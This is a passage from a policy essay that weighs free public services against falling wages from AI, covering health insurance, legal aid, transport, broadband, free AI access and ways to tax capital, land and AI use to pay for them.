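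She can usually keep the same policy for up to 18 months under a federal law known as COBRA. But according to *Unemployment, Health Insurance, and the COVID-19 Recession* (2020), she must pay the full premium plus a 2% fee. At 2026 prices, that is about $2,400 a month, compared with $620 when she had a job. Nishiyama (2026), in *The Impact of Job Displacement on Health Insurance Status*, reports that only about 130,000 of the 11.5 million unemployed adults under 65 had COBRA cover in 2017, though many of the others would not have qualified.

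Nishiyama also studied 486 workers who lost their jobs between 2014 and 2016. The share with insurance from their own employer fell by 18 percentage points within a month and was still 17 points lower after a year. By then, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 had allowed states to open Medicaid to more adults on low incomes and people to buy subsidised insurance on public marketplaces. Medicaid enrolment among these workers rose by more than 12 points in states that expanded the programme but didn't change elsewhere. Nishiyama found no clear increase in private insurance that people bought for themselves.

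Researchers disagree about how many people become uninsured after losing a job. Schaller and Zerpa (2026), in *Job Loss and Health Insurance Coverage*, found that job loss reduced coverage by about 16 percentage points before 2014 and by about 10 points afterwards. Agarwal and Sommers found no increase in the uninsured rate after job loss in 2014–16, according to a summary by Tradeoffs, a health policy news organisation. All these results may understate how much coverage people would lose in a large AI shock, because American unemployment was falling in 2014–16 and many people could soon find another job with insurance.

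AI may also take jobs from the people who rely most on insurance from work. KFF finds that employers' plans cover 82.5% of people under 65 with incomes at least four times the poverty line, but only 22.5% of those below twice the line. If well-paid office workers are among the first to lose their jobs, many will lose their family's insurance too. In early 2020, 7.7 million American workers lost jobs that came with insurance, and those policies also covered 6.9 million dependants, according to the American Hospital Association's *Study estimates employee-based coverage losses since June* (2020). *Short-run Effects of Job Loss on Health Conditions, Health Insurance* (Schaller and Stevens, 2014) found that workers who had relied on their job for insurance saw doctors less and used fewer prescription drugs after losing it.

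Medicaid is about to become less reliable for people without work. Under a 2025 law, many adults in the expanded programme will have to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering. Looking for a job generally won't count, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *A guide to reducing coverage losses through effective implementation*. ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that the rule starts in January 2027, though states may wait until July to cut people off, and that Democrats hope to reverse it when they take control of Congress.

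KFF's *A Closer Look at the Work Requirement Provisions* (2025) gives the example of John, who is out of work in April and May, works 80 hours in June and applies for Medicaid in July. He would qualify in a state that checks only the month before he applies, but not in one that checks three months. If rejected, he would also be barred from marketplace subsidies. The Congressional Budget Office expects the work requirement to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured in 2034, according to AcademyHealth (2026), an association of health researchers. The law exempts some people, such as parents of young children, but a work requirement makes little sense if AI has removed the jobs.

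Insurance through work may encourage employers to automate. An employer that replaces a worker earning $50,000 with software also saves the $20,832 it spends on her insurance, which adds over 40% to the savings from her salary. If general taxes paid for health care instead, employers would no longer have this extra reason to replace her.

AI could make health care cheaper. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 80,000 women, software rated each scan and sent most to one radiologist instead of two. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, and they found at least as many cancers. Savings on paperwork look smaller so far. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, one program that drafts doctors' notes cut their writing time by about a tenth, and another made no clear difference. Where patients are waiting, hospitals will probably use the saved time to see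 more of them, which would shorten queues rather than lower spending. That could still help British households that pay privately for physiotherapy or counselling because NHS waits are long.

Britain should protect the NHS as wages fall, but shouldn't count it as compensation for lost pay. In the United States, separating health insurance from work would do more for an office worker with a family than all four of the new services UCL proposed, although it would cost far more. It would help most if it were in place before the layoffs, since people need insurance from the day they lose their jobs.

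### Legal help

The UCL group lists legal services among its seven basic services but gives them no budget, and its extra £3 billion for democracy pays for local assemblies.

A scheme for workers who might lose their pay should include legal help, because job loss creates legal problems. A tenant who misses the rent may face eviction, a lender may sue, an employer may have broken the rules on redundancy, and the benefits office may wrongly refuse a claim. Since 2013, legal aid in England and Wales has covered few disputes about debt, employment or benefits. Since 2023, however, anyone at risk of losing their home has been able to get free advice and a lawyer at the hearing.

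Most of the good evidence on free lawyers comes from American eviction courts. In *Legal Assistance for Evictions*, Caspi and Rafkin (2024) randomly offered lawyers to 307 tenants in Memphis, Tennessee, and compared them with 833 who received no offer. In the comparison group, 61% had an eviction judgment against them within 180 days. Having a lawyer reduced that share by 22.5 percentage points and roughly halved the amount tenants owed.

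Much of that benefit depended on cash. For the first part of the trial, the lawyers could help tenants claim from a $100 million emergency fund that paid overdue rent. After the fund closed in January 2023, lawyers could still delay evictions, but the reduction in judgments within 180 days was only 8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Legal help probably depends on cash in England too, where a court must order an eviction if the tenant owes at least three months' rent both when the landlord gives notice and at the hearing. A lawyer who can find money to bring the debt below that level may prevent the eviction, but legal argument alone will often fail.

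Tenants still valued the help highly. In a survey after the fund had closed, Caspi and Rafkin gave tenants real choices between a lawyer and various sums of cash. On average, tenants wanted $691 to give up the lawyer, about twice what one cost. Even when offered $1,000, 42% preferred a lawyer, although applicants' average income was only about $1,400 a month. More of them mentioned reduced stress or help with negotiating than the chance of winning in court. Legal help is one of the few services with direct evidence that recipients value it at more than its cost.

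Other studies have found both large effects and none. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (2001, online edition 2024) reports a much older New York trial in which courts ruled against 22% of tenants with a lawyer and 51% of those without. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) cites a large Californian trial that found no effect on eviction orders. Local law and the availability of money for rent may explain some of the difference.

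Collinson and colleagues also studied what happened to rents when New York City began to offer tenants free lawyers, one postcode area at a time. Cassidy and Currie, in *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, had already found that the programme helped tenants in court, and cases with a lawyer lasted nearly three months longer. But advertised rents rose by about 1%, or $22 to $38 a month, within two years. Collinson and colleagues estimate that the average tenant household was worse off by the equivalent of nearly $12 a month, even after counting the value of protection to people whose earnings had fallen.

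There is good reason to give tenants emergency help with rent as well as lawyers. When an eviction case drags on and the rent goes unpaid, landlords lose money, and they can pass some of the loss on to other tenants. If a public fund pays the arrears, the tenant may keep her home without that loss. Taxpayers bear the cost instead, which seems fairer than charging other renters.

AI could ease the shortage of lawyers, which is already a problem in places that promise everyone a lawyer. In Kansas City, free representation reduced eviction judgments, but *Investigating the Impact of Kansas City’s Tenant Right to Counsel Program* (2026) finds that legal services still have too few staff to meet demand. In a randomised trial with 127 American law students, AI tools made them much more productive on most tasks. A tool that drafts a benefit appeal in a minute could let an adviser help several times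 as many people.

Errors are more dangerous when no adviser checks the work. Stanford researchers found in 2024 that AI research tools from two big legal publishers made up or misdescribed the law in 17% to 33% of their answers. Newer models should do better, but a tenant would have trouble spotting the remaining mistakes, and even lawyers miss them. In 2025 the High Court in London criticised lawyers for a homeless man who had cited five cases that didn't exist. The judges couldn't establish whether AI had invented the cases, but they warned the profession about the risk.

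Landlords and lenders can use the same AI tools. If AI makes it cheaper to file claims, they may file many more, and tenants will need more help to be as well protected as before.

Legal help for tenants facing eviction would be cheap. Landlords in England and Wales bring roughly 100,000 possession claims a year. If a lawyer cost £1,000 a case, representing every tenant would cost £100 million a year, about a quarter of 1% of the cost of UCL's proposed package of universal basic services. The cost would still be modest if job losses tripled the number of claims. Legal help doesn't replace wages, but it can keep people from losing their homes when they temporarily lose income, so it should be a high priority. Training housing lawyers takes years, so the government should begin before demand rises.

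### Transport

Free buses save money only for people who already pay fares. In the survey that Portes and colleagues used, just under a fifth of working-age households had spent anything on buses. The average across all working-age households was £1.92 a week, which implies about £10 a week for those that had spent something. The UCL figure of £21.20 a week is roughly double that because it includes extra trips, which don't leave a household with any more cash.

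A regular commuter could save more. Single bus fares in England are mostly capped at £3, so two trips a day, five days a week, cost up to £30. Free bus travel at that saving would offset most of a 10% pay cut for a worker taking home £422 a week. It would replace very little of her pay if she lost her job and stopped commuting. A better-paid clerk who commutes by train would gain nothing in either case. Extending the scheme to trams and underground trains would raise the UCL estimate from £5.2 billion to as much as £12.3 billion a year, though Reed considered the higher figure too high because most towns have neither.

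Governments can abolish fares quickly, as Luxembourg and Tallinn have shown. Luxembourg made ordinary travel free on all its buses, trams and trains in March 2020. Fares had covered less than a tenth of the cost, so it gave up little revenue. Tallinn, the capital of Estonia, made public transport free for residents in 2013. A year later, researchers found that use had risen by 14%, but the evidence was mixed on whether unemployed people could get around more easily. The increase might be larger in Britain, because Tallinn already had low fares and good services. But the UCL costing implies an increase that looks high. If each trip cost the same, working-age people would make about 2.6 times as many bus trips.

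There is better evidence that free travel helps people look for work. In an experiment reported in 2014, the economist David Phillips gave public transport credit to randomly chosen clients of an employment agency in Washington, D.C. Over the first two weeks, their combined number of job applications and interviews was 19% higher than that of clients who received no credit. People who lived far from jobs responded most. Recipients may also have found work sooner, but the evidence for this was weaker.

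A later trial in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, found that transport subsidies at first improved young people's chances of getting a permanent job, but a follow-up four years later found no lasting effect. Help with fares may therefore get people into work sooner without changing their long-term employment. It would do even less if AI had reduced the number of jobs, because people who received the help would often get jobs that other applicants would otherwise have got.

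For people who no longer expect to work, buses are mainly useful for shopping, medical appointments and seeing friends. These trips can matter a great deal to people who have lost their colleagues as well as their income. But many people without a car need more frequent buses more than they need free ones.

Driverless vehicles could make better public transport affordable. Suppose a bus costs £60 an hour to run, including £30 for the driver. If remote supervision and extra equipment for a driverless bus cost £10 an hour, the total would fall to £40, and a council could run three buses for the price of two. Small driverless vehicles might also serve villages where a full-sized bus would be nearly empty. But driverless vehicles would put drivers out of work, and cheap driverless taxis could draw passengers away from buses and add to traffic. A government shouldn't count on these savings until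 it can buy such vehicles at a known price.

As a response to AI, free travel should probably go to anyone who loses a job, from the first day. British jobseekers can already get half-price train tickets, but generally only after three months out of work. The passes that older and disabled people held in the UCL data cost about £116 each a year, or perhaps £160 at today's prices. Giving one to 3 million jobless people would cost about £500 million a year. The government might do more good by spending the rest of the £5.2 billion on extra buses, which would help people with and without jobs.

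### Phones, broadband and television

Unlike free homes, free information services would benefit nearly everyone, but only a little. The table reconstructs the £19.9 billion estimate from Reed's weekly prices, using about 26.7 million households and 50 million adults. It then updates the estimate to 2026 prices, using 27.5 million households and 55 million adults.

| Service | UCL price per week | UCL cost per year | 2026 price per week | 2026 cost per year |
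| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadband, per household | £5.00 | £6.9bn | £3.71 | £5.3bn |
| Phone, per adult | £3.50 | £9.1bn | £1.50 | £4.3bn |
| Television licence, per household | £2.80 | £3.9bn | £3.45 | £4.9bn |
| Total | | £19.9bn | | £14.5bn |

The 2026 licence costs £180 a year. The other two prices add up to the £5.21 a week that the Minimum Income Standard allows a single adult for phone, broadband and similar services. The split between them is a guess, but doubling the phone's share would raise the total only to about £16.7 billion. Reed's phone price also included a basic handset, so the comparison makes 2026 look slightly cheaper than it should. Even so, the service would cost little more than half as much as in 2017 after inflation, probably because of competition between suppliers.

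The service costs so much because it pays a bill for everyone, including people who can easily afford it. At 2026 prices, the £14.5 billion comes to about £4.30 per person per week. Most people would keep the phone and broadband they already have, so the effect would be much like a small universal cash payment.

A narrower scheme could do more for people who aren't online. According to the UCL report, 17% of people earning less than £20,000 never used the internet, compared with 2% of those earning more than £40,000. Some people who are offline may lack skills or interest more than money. What counts as a basic connection is also debatable. In 2016 the Minimum Income Standard panels thought a single adult could manage with mobile data, and allowed £2.96 a week for phone and internet. Reed included home broadband because he thought a universal service should offer it to everybody.

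From the end of 2021, a targeted US subsidy, the Affordable Connectivity Program, took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of low-income households, or more on tribal lands. About 23 million households had joined by the time the money ran out in mid-2024, and Congress didn't renew it. In a government survey of participants, about two thirds said they had no internet connection or an unreliable one before the programme. That is good evidence of need, although people who use a subsidy have reason to stress how much it helps them.

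The end of the programme also shows that a popular service can disappear, as Standing warns. Covering those 23 million households at $30 a month each would have cost about $8 billion a year. A government short of revenue after a fall in wages might well end a similar service.

Broadband is one of the more useful services for someone who has lost her job, because she needs it to apply for work and claim benefits. British companies already sell cheaper packages to people on benefits, usually for £12 to £20 a month, but only about one eligible household in ten has one. The government could pay for a basic package automatically when someone claims Universal Credit. At £15 a month, covering 3 million households would cost £540 million a year. That would be a much better use of money than paying everybody's phone bill, though it would save each household only about £3.50 a week.

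### Free access to AI

If information is a basic service, it may soon have to include AI. In the most ambitious example so far, South Korea's government invited bids in July 2026 to provide a free chatbot for all 52 million citizens, along with software that can help them use public services. *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026) reports that half the models must be Korean and that the scheme runs until 2030. Testing has since begun, according to TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’*.

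Most other government deals are for public employees. In *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, OpenAI offers to waive its usual software licence fee of $15 per user per month for American federal, state, local and tribal governments, and to halve their usage charges. The agreement builds on a federal offer from 2025. Citizens gain only if officials use the tools to provide better services.

Britain considered something closer to the Korean plan. In 2025 the *Guardian* reported that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had discussed a deal with OpenAI's Sam Altman to give everyone in the country ChatGPT Plus, the company's paid chatbot, for up to £2 billion, but the deal never happened. If that price covered a year, it would have been about 59p a week per person, compared with around £4.60 a week for a normal subscription, a discount that no service in the UCL package matches.

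Most people used a free chatbot or none at all, so the discount would have saved most households nothing and left them no more money for rent. Users would have gained better answers, for example when drafting a benefit appeal or learning bookkeeping. Many would probably value that at more than 59p a week, so the service could still be worth buying.

Giving people a good AI assistant would also do little to protect their wages. An insurance clerk could use it to write a better job application, but so could the other applicants. If the assistant can do her old job, giving her access to it won't make employers need her again. It might help her start a small business, though she would face many competitors with the same tool.

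A country that gives everyone one company's product may also find it hard to switch when the price rises. Buying from several suppliers reduces this risk, and South Korea's quota for domestic models may help too. On balance, free AI access is cheap enough to be worth trying, particularly in libraries, schools and advice centres, but it doesn't cushion people against lower pay.

### Universal basic compute

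Altman's idea of universal basic compute goes further than free access, because people could sell their share of an AI system's capacity as well as use it. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (May 2024) reported that he had suggested on a podcast giving everybody "a slice of GPT-7's compute", referring to a model that was then hypothetical. In February 2025 he raised the similar idea of a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI’s benefits may not be widely distributed* (2025).

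The value of a slice would depend on whether it is a fixed amount of computing or a fixed share of the total. A fixed amount works like the free electricity allowance that Büchs proposed. It guarantees that people can use AI, but it would be a poor source of income, because computing keeps getting cheaper. If the price fell by 90%, an allowance that sold for £10 a week would sell for £1.

A fixed share would keep its value better, because it would grow as companies built more data centres. But the computing would have to earn about £34 billion a year, after electricity and staff costs, to pay each of 65 million people £10 a week. The insurance couple would then get £20 a week towards the £600 they had lost.

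Most people have no use for a large amount of computing, so they would sell it. Millions of individuals selling small amounts to a few big companies would probably get a bad price. A public fund could more simply sell the capacity and pay everyone a dividend, which would amount to universal basic capital. This would be riskier than an ordinary fund if each slice of computing ran only one company's model, since a better rival could make the slices nearly worthless. A stake in the hardware would be safer if Growiec and colleagues are right that hardware will stay scarce.

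Altman seems to have moved in this direction. The commentator Nicolle Weeks quotes him as saying that he believes in basic income less than he once did and now favours collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else". She adds that an OpenAI policy paper proposes a public wealth fund. A government that acquires assets for its citizens would do better to buy shares in many companies, including those that own data centres, and let people spend the dividends on whatever they need.

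## Who pays when tax from wages falls

Free services need money every year, and in Britain and the United States the largest part of government revenue comes from people's pay. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes Britain's official budget forecasts, expects the government to raise £1,316 billion in 2026–27. Its *Brief guide to the public finances* (2026) puts income tax and National Insurance at about £580 billion of this, or 44%, and VAT, the main tax on spending, at £186 billion, or 14%.

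Most income tax comes from work, though some comes from pensions, savings and rents. The OBR's *Income tax* (2025) estimates that the tax raised £329 billion in 2025–26, slightly more than the health and education departments now spend on running costs. In the United States, personal income tax supplies about half of federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third. Without the tax on investment income, the two together supply roughly three quarters of federal revenue.

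The insurance clerk who takes home £600 a week earns about £38,700 a year before tax. She and her employer together pay about £12,400 a year in income tax and National Insurance. If she lives alone and loses her job, she can claim benefits worth about £12,400 a year, including help with rent. The government is about £25,000 a year worse off, before counting lost VAT. If her pay falls by 10% instead, the government loses about £1,700, or 13% of the tax on her job. Tax falls by a larger percentage than pay because the first part of her salary is tax-free.

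### Testing the UCL tax change

Portes and colleagues would pay for the services by cutting the personal allowance by £7,200, which they expected to raise £45 billion a year. A basic-rate taxpayer pays the full £1,440 in extra tax as long as she earns more than £11,500. Someone whose salary drops from £25,000 to £17,500 therefore still pays all of this extra tax, but someone who loses all her earnings pays none of it.

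If one taxpayer in ten lost all their earnings, £4.5 billion of the £45 billion would disappear, slightly more than the whole food budget. The amount each remaining taxpayer would have to pay is

£1,440 / (1 − share of taxpayers who lose all their earnings).

If a tenth of taxpayers have no earnings, the cost to each remaining taxpayer rises by £160 a year to £1,600. That is affordable, but abolishing the £11,500 allowance altogether would take at most £2,300 from a basic-rate taxpayer, so the method fails once about 37% of taxpayers have no earnings. Anything above £1,440 would also use up part of the last £4,300 of the allowance, which was supposed to fund the £20 supplement.

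Revenue from existing taxes would fall by much more. The table gives rough estimates for the three test cases, using the 2017 costing for the UCL measure and 2026 figures for everything else. It assumes total pay is £1.35 trillion, taxes on pay raise £500 billion, and each £1 cut from a basic-rate worker's pay costs the government 43p.

| Test case | Lost from the £45bn | Lost from existing taxes on pay |
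| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay falls by 10% for everyone | Almost nothing | About £58bn |
| Pay falls by 30% for the lower-paid half | About £2bn | About £42bn |
| One worker in ten loses all earnings | Up to £4.5bn | About £50bn |

In the third case, the government might also pay up to £37 billion in extra benefits if the 3 million people who lost their jobs all lived alone. The main threat to new services is therefore that they would have to compete with the NHS, schools and pensions for much less money. Britain already has a £133 billion deficit. The OBR expects it to fall to £68 billion by 2031–32, partly because rising pay will push more income above frozen tax thresholds, which would not happen if wages fell.

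If wages don't fall, UCL's proposed cut to the personal tax allowance would still roughly pay for the four services. The allowance is now £12,570 (*Spring Forecast 2026 Snapshot*, 2026), and about 39 million people pay income tax, up from about 31 million in 2017. Cutting the allowance by £7,200 would raise at least £56 billion. The services would cost about the same at today's prices: £29 billion for housing, £14.5 billion for information, perhaps £7 billion for buses and £5.6 billion for food.

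Even if income tax revenue held up, it could depend more heavily on a few high earners, because AI might make a few people much richer while holding down everyone else's pay. Portes warned about this dependence in 2017 and said it was already visible in Britain, where the top tenth of taxpayers now pay about 60% of income tax. Collecting a flat £1,440 from nearly every worker reduces that dependence, but it takes more from the people whose wages are falling.

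### Taxing capital

What a government can raise from work depends on how much of national income goes to workers:

tax on work as a share of national income = average tax rate × labour share.

An average tax of 30% on wages raises 18% of national income when the labour share is 60%, and 10% when it is 33%. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prove that the most a government can raise by taxing labour approaches zero as the labour share does. In the worst case of Korinek and Suh's model, the labour share is 18%. Even a 100% tax on pay would then raise less than half the share of national income that the British government now collects, and few people would work for no take-home pay.

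The obvious alternative is to tax the owners of capital, whom most tax systems treat more gently. Dynan and colleagues estimate the American federal tax rate on extra capital income from AI for their most severe scenario, in which owners of capital receive all the gains:

- New investments that earn only an ordinary return pay about 10%.
- Existing assets and exceptional profits pay 28%, because a 21% corporate tax comes first and an effective 9% capital gains tax takes part of the rest.
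- If half of the income is of each kind, the average is 19%. Dynan and colleagues reduce this to 15% to allow for evasion.

The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% in tax on all their income. After 30 years, federal debt in this scenario is lower by 49% of GDP than it would be without the extra growth from AI. If the government taxed the new income at 25.9%, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP.

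Government debt is lower even though 6% fewer people work, because the economy grows so much faster. This seriously challenges the idea that a falling labour share must bankrupt the state. But most of the improvement comes from holding down spending. In the mildest scenario, debt is lower by 39% of GDP, and 30 of those 39 points come from benefits and services growing more slowly than the economy. A government that kept free services in line with rising living standards, as the Autonomy Institute wants, would have to give up much of that gain.

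Korinek and Lockwood would tax exceptional profits heavily and ordinary returns lightly. Suppose investors will build a data centre only if they expect to earn 5% a year, and it earns 20% because it has few competitors. The government could take most of the other 15 points without deterring investors, but taxing the first 5 might stop them from building. Exceptional profits are hard to tell apart from ordinary returns, however, since a 20% return may only compensate investors for the risk that the project would fail.

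Owners can also move their money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes fairly small responses to a wealth tax. With a 2% tax, people would move about 4% of their shares offshore and conceal or reclassify about 1.5% of the rest, so the tax would collect about 95p of each expected pound. Marius Brülhart and colleagues found a much larger response in Switzerland, where reported wealth rose by more than 40% within six years when a canton cut its wealth tax by one percentage point. The size of the response depends largely on how easily people can hide assets or move. Growiec and colleagues think effective capital taxes would often need international agreement, which would take years to negotiate and could collapse if one large country refused to join.

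### Taxing consumption and land

A tax on spending is harder to avoid by moving a company's headquarters. Korinek and Lockwood think it should become the main source of revenue as the labour share falls. Over a lifetime, if people spend everything they have,

spending before tax × (1 + t) = existing wealth + earnings

where t is the rate of consumption tax, future amounts are in today's values, and benefits are left out for simplicity. If t is 25%, each £100 of wealth or earnings buys £80 of goods. The tax therefore works like a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% levy on the wealth people already own. It doesn't penalise saving, because the rate is the same whether someone spends now or in ten years.

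Korinek and Lockwood also prove that a government could replace a tax on ordinary capital income with a consumption tax and leave everyone at least as well off. The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their relative earning power never changes. Neither assumption is realistic for a clerk whose skills have just lost their value. The result is still a good reason to be cautious about taxing investment, but it only weakly supports ruling out such taxes during a wave of layoffs.

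Britain could raise £45 billion by increasing VAT from 20% to about 25%, assuming people didn't cut their spending. If a worker who takes home £422 a week spends £200 of it on things that carry full VAT, the increase would cost her about £8 a week. Cutting the allowance would cost her £27.69 a week. The VAT increase would cost her less because retired people and wealthy owners pay VAT too, and because rent and most food are exempt or zero-rated. But a jobless person would also pay the higher VAT, whereas cutting the allowance would not increase their income tax. VAT revenue would fall if workers had less to spend and the owners of capital saved their gains or spent them abroad.

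Landowners cannot move their land abroad to avoid a tax, and taxing land doesn't reduce the supply. Data centres and factories need land, so its owners may gain from AI without doing anything. British land is worth roughly £7 trillion, so an annual tax of about 0.65% would raise £45 billion. The rate would need to be slightly higher because the tax would lower land prices.

If the land under the clerk's flat is worth £100,000, she would pay £650 a year in land tax, less than half what the allowance cut would cost her. She would still owe it after losing her job, though the government could let her defer payment until she sold the flat. Growiec and colleagues identify a practical problem in valuing land separately from the buildings on it, and note that natural resources have long earned less than 5% of national income. A land tax could pay for a set of free services, but it couldn't replace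 the £580 billion from income tax and National Insurance.

### Taxing AI, especially when its owners are abroad

A more direct idea is to tax the use of AI. AI companies usually measure use in tokens, short pieces of text that are often part of a word. Wossnig lists several American proposals from 2026. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10% surcharge, with the money reserved for displaced workers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, mentioned a 3% levy on revenue from AI models.

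*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that a token tax would follow actual use, be easy to audit and carry little risk for innovation. A tax on computing operations could discourage innovation much more. However, Wossnig reports an objection from Dave Friedman, a critic of Cuban's plan, that AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could shrink the count without changing the service. The tax would then raise less money even if auditors confirmed the count.

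Friedman also points out that the price of a token has been falling about two-hundredfold a year. A tax of £1 per million tokens would be 10% of a £10 price. A year later, the price would be 5p and the tax would be 20 times the price. A percentage tax avoids this problem, but its revenue depends on total sales. At 3%, Britons would have to spend £1.5 trillion a year on AI, nearly half of national income, to fund £45 billion of services. At 10%, they would have to spend £450 billion.

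Korinek and Lockwood would apply a token tax only to final consumers, because taxing business use would make production more expensive, much as a tax on machinery does. This would exempt an insurer that replaces a clerk with software, the kind of use that reduces tax revenue most. British consumers already pay VAT on chatbot subscriptions, so the tax would amount to a higher VAT rate on AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, by contrast, want to tax firms for each task they automate, to slow layoffs. If the tax did slow layoffs, it would protect tax revenue from wages but raise less itself.

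Economists disagree about whether there will be much AI income to tax. Growiec and colleagues expect revenue from a token tax to dwindle as software's share of national income shrinks. Wossnig assumes that a few owners can keep charging high fees, which amount to about an eighth of national output in the model. In Britain today, an eighth would be about £400 billion, and an 11% levy on that would fund the UCL services. The answer depends mainly on how much AI companies compete. If several offer similar models, Growiec and colleagues are more likely to be right.

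For a country that imports its AI, such as Britain, competition also determines how much ordinary tax the government keeps. Suppose a wholesaler replaces an accounts clerk on £38,700 with American software. The wholesaler saves £43,755 in wages and employer National Insurance, and the government loses £12,371 in tax on her pay. The software licence fee is a business expense, so the wholesaler pays 25% corporation tax only on the savings left after the fee.

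| Yearly licence fee | Extra profit in Britain | Extra corporation tax | Net loss of tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £5,000 | £38,755 | £9,689 | £2,682 |
| £25,000 | £18,755 | £4,689 | £7,682 |
| £40,000 | £3,755 | £939 | £11,432 |

If the software is cheap, the savings stay in Britain as profits or lower prices, and the government can tax much of them. If it is expensive, most of the money goes abroad in fees. Wossnig finds that corporation tax, robot taxes and token taxes largely miss these fees. A tax on British residents' wealth misses them too, because the owners live abroad. In the model, foreigners eventually own about 70% of the capital in the importing country. In a country that owns its AI, such as the United States, the income stays at home and the government can tax it progressively.

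The importing country's best option in the model is a levy on the licence fee before it leaves the country. A levy of about 29% on a £40,000 licence would replace all the lost tax, though the supplier might pass some of it on to the wholesaler. Britain already has a 2% digital services tax, which covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces, and could extend it to AI. But a levy may also be the hardest option for Britain to impose alone. The American government strongly opposes digital services taxes and has threatened tariffs in response. The tax treaty between the two countries would be an obstacle to a withholding tax on licence payments, because it generally lets only the recipient's country tax royalties.

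### Owning shares as well as taxing them

A government can also collect income from foreign AI companies by buying their shares. Trammell and Ho point out that a sovereign wealth fund, which holds assets for the state, receives dividends from a company wherever it operates or moves. This makes a fund especially useful to a country that imports AI, such as Britain, because it can buy shares in American companies without the US government's permission.

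Dynan and colleagues see other advantages in a fund. Companies try hard to reduce their tax so that they can pay shareholders more, and a fund would receive some of that money as a shareholder. Voters may also regard dividends as income the country has earned. A later government can cut a tax rate with a narrow majority, but would find it harder to give away a large stake. But it could still spend the fund's capital, and would be tempted to in a slump.

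Korinek and Lockwood think funds that own shares are useful mainly as insurance. Returns on the shares should rise if AI transforms the economy and tax revenue from wages falls, while if AI disappoints, returns are modest but workers keep paying tax. The insurance would be incomplete if most of the gains went to companies that don't sell shares to the public. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that privately held companies' portion of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

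The fund would also need £1.1 trillion, about a third of Britain's annual national income, to spend £45 billion a year at 4% of its value. Building it by saving £10 billion a year at a 7% return would take 32 years. Borrowing the money would be faster, but the government would gain only if the shares returned more than the interest rate, which was 5.648% for 30-year borrowing in early November 2026. Norway avoided this problem by building its fund from oil revenue.

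A small fund would still be a sensible start, because a government could enlarge it if the labour share began to fall. Dynan and colleagues suggest a law that starts share purchases automatically when capital's share of income passes a set level. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, an announcement of OpenAI Foundation funding, Siddarth and Zaremba propose tax rates or dividends that respond to the labour share. They list essential services as one way to share the proceeds. Automatic rules would help because politicians may not agree on what is happening until the revenue has gone.

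### Whether the state would keep paying

All these sources of money depend on a government that wants to support people who earn little. Trammell and Ho describe an argument that governments might stop wanting to. After the Industrial Revolution, employers benefited from skilled and healthy workers, and literacy and city life helped those workers organise. They could strike if the elite refused them the vote. If robots did all the work, a strike would achieve nothing, and democracy and the welfare state might eventually disappear.

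Trammell and Ho counter that rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the old. Wealthy people also have reasons to keep one another paying taxes, since each one's taxes help fund a legal system that punishes the others for evasion. This does not have to end when most people stop working, though Trammell and Ho accept that it would be reasonable to want a stronger guarantee.

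Pensioners are an unusually favourable example, however, because they vote in large numbers and most workers expect to become pensioners. In Britain they receive £170 billion of the £353 billion welfare budget. Jobless people of working age are a closer comparison, and out-of-work benefits leave a single adult with only 24% of what she needs after rent and council tax. The evidence suggests that a state will keep paying people it doesn't need as workers, but it may not pay them enough to meet their needs.

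Free services wouldn't give citizens any control over capital. At the other extreme, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen machinery with a "kill switch", so that people could stop production, much as they now do by striking. They offer this as an illustration and acknowledge that it would be dangerous if done badly. Publicly owned shares are a more practical way for voters to keep some economic power.

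### Whether services or cash are easier to cut

A government can reduce the value of cash benefits without announcing a cut. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) projects that benefits other than the state pension will cost 6.4% of GDP in 2075–76 if they keep pace with earnings, but 3.1% if they rise only with prices. Cash can be very secure if the rule for increasing it is generous. The cost of the state pension, for example, rises from 5% to 9% of GDP, partly because the pension goes up each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5%.

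These comparisons assume that pay rises faster than prices. If AI lowered wages, a benefit linked to prices would keep its value, while one linked to earnings could fall with the wages it was meant to replace. A government preparing for both possibilities should promise whichever increase is higher, as it does for pensioners, though that would be expensive.

Services have a mixed record too. They are probably harder to abolish than cash payments but easier to run down. According to Portes and colleagues, bus fares rose by 58% in real terms between 1980 and 2014. Between April 2012 and September 2014, Britain built 2,298 social homes and sold 22,899. Legal aid became much narrower in 2013. A government can also keep a service free but let the queues grow, which leads some NHS patients to pay for private physiotherapy.

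Who receives the help seems to matter more than whether it comes as a service or as cash. In 2017 the Conservatives proposed ending universal free school lunches for younger pupils, which Portes says was highly unpopular. In 2024 a Labour government took winter fuel payments away from most pensioners, and the following year it restored them to most of those who had lost them. Both the lunches, a service, and the fuel payments, a cash benefit, went to families across the income scale. By contrast, legal aid and working-age benefits mostly help people with less political influence. Dynan and colleagues suggest that services open to everyone might win wider support than means-tested benefits and carry less stigma.

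By that reasoning, free buses and broadband would be the safest parts of the UCL scheme. The homes and meals would be the most vulnerable, even though they are worth far more to the people who get them. Making social housing available to middle earners, as Vienna does, could protect it politically, but the government would have to build many more homes.

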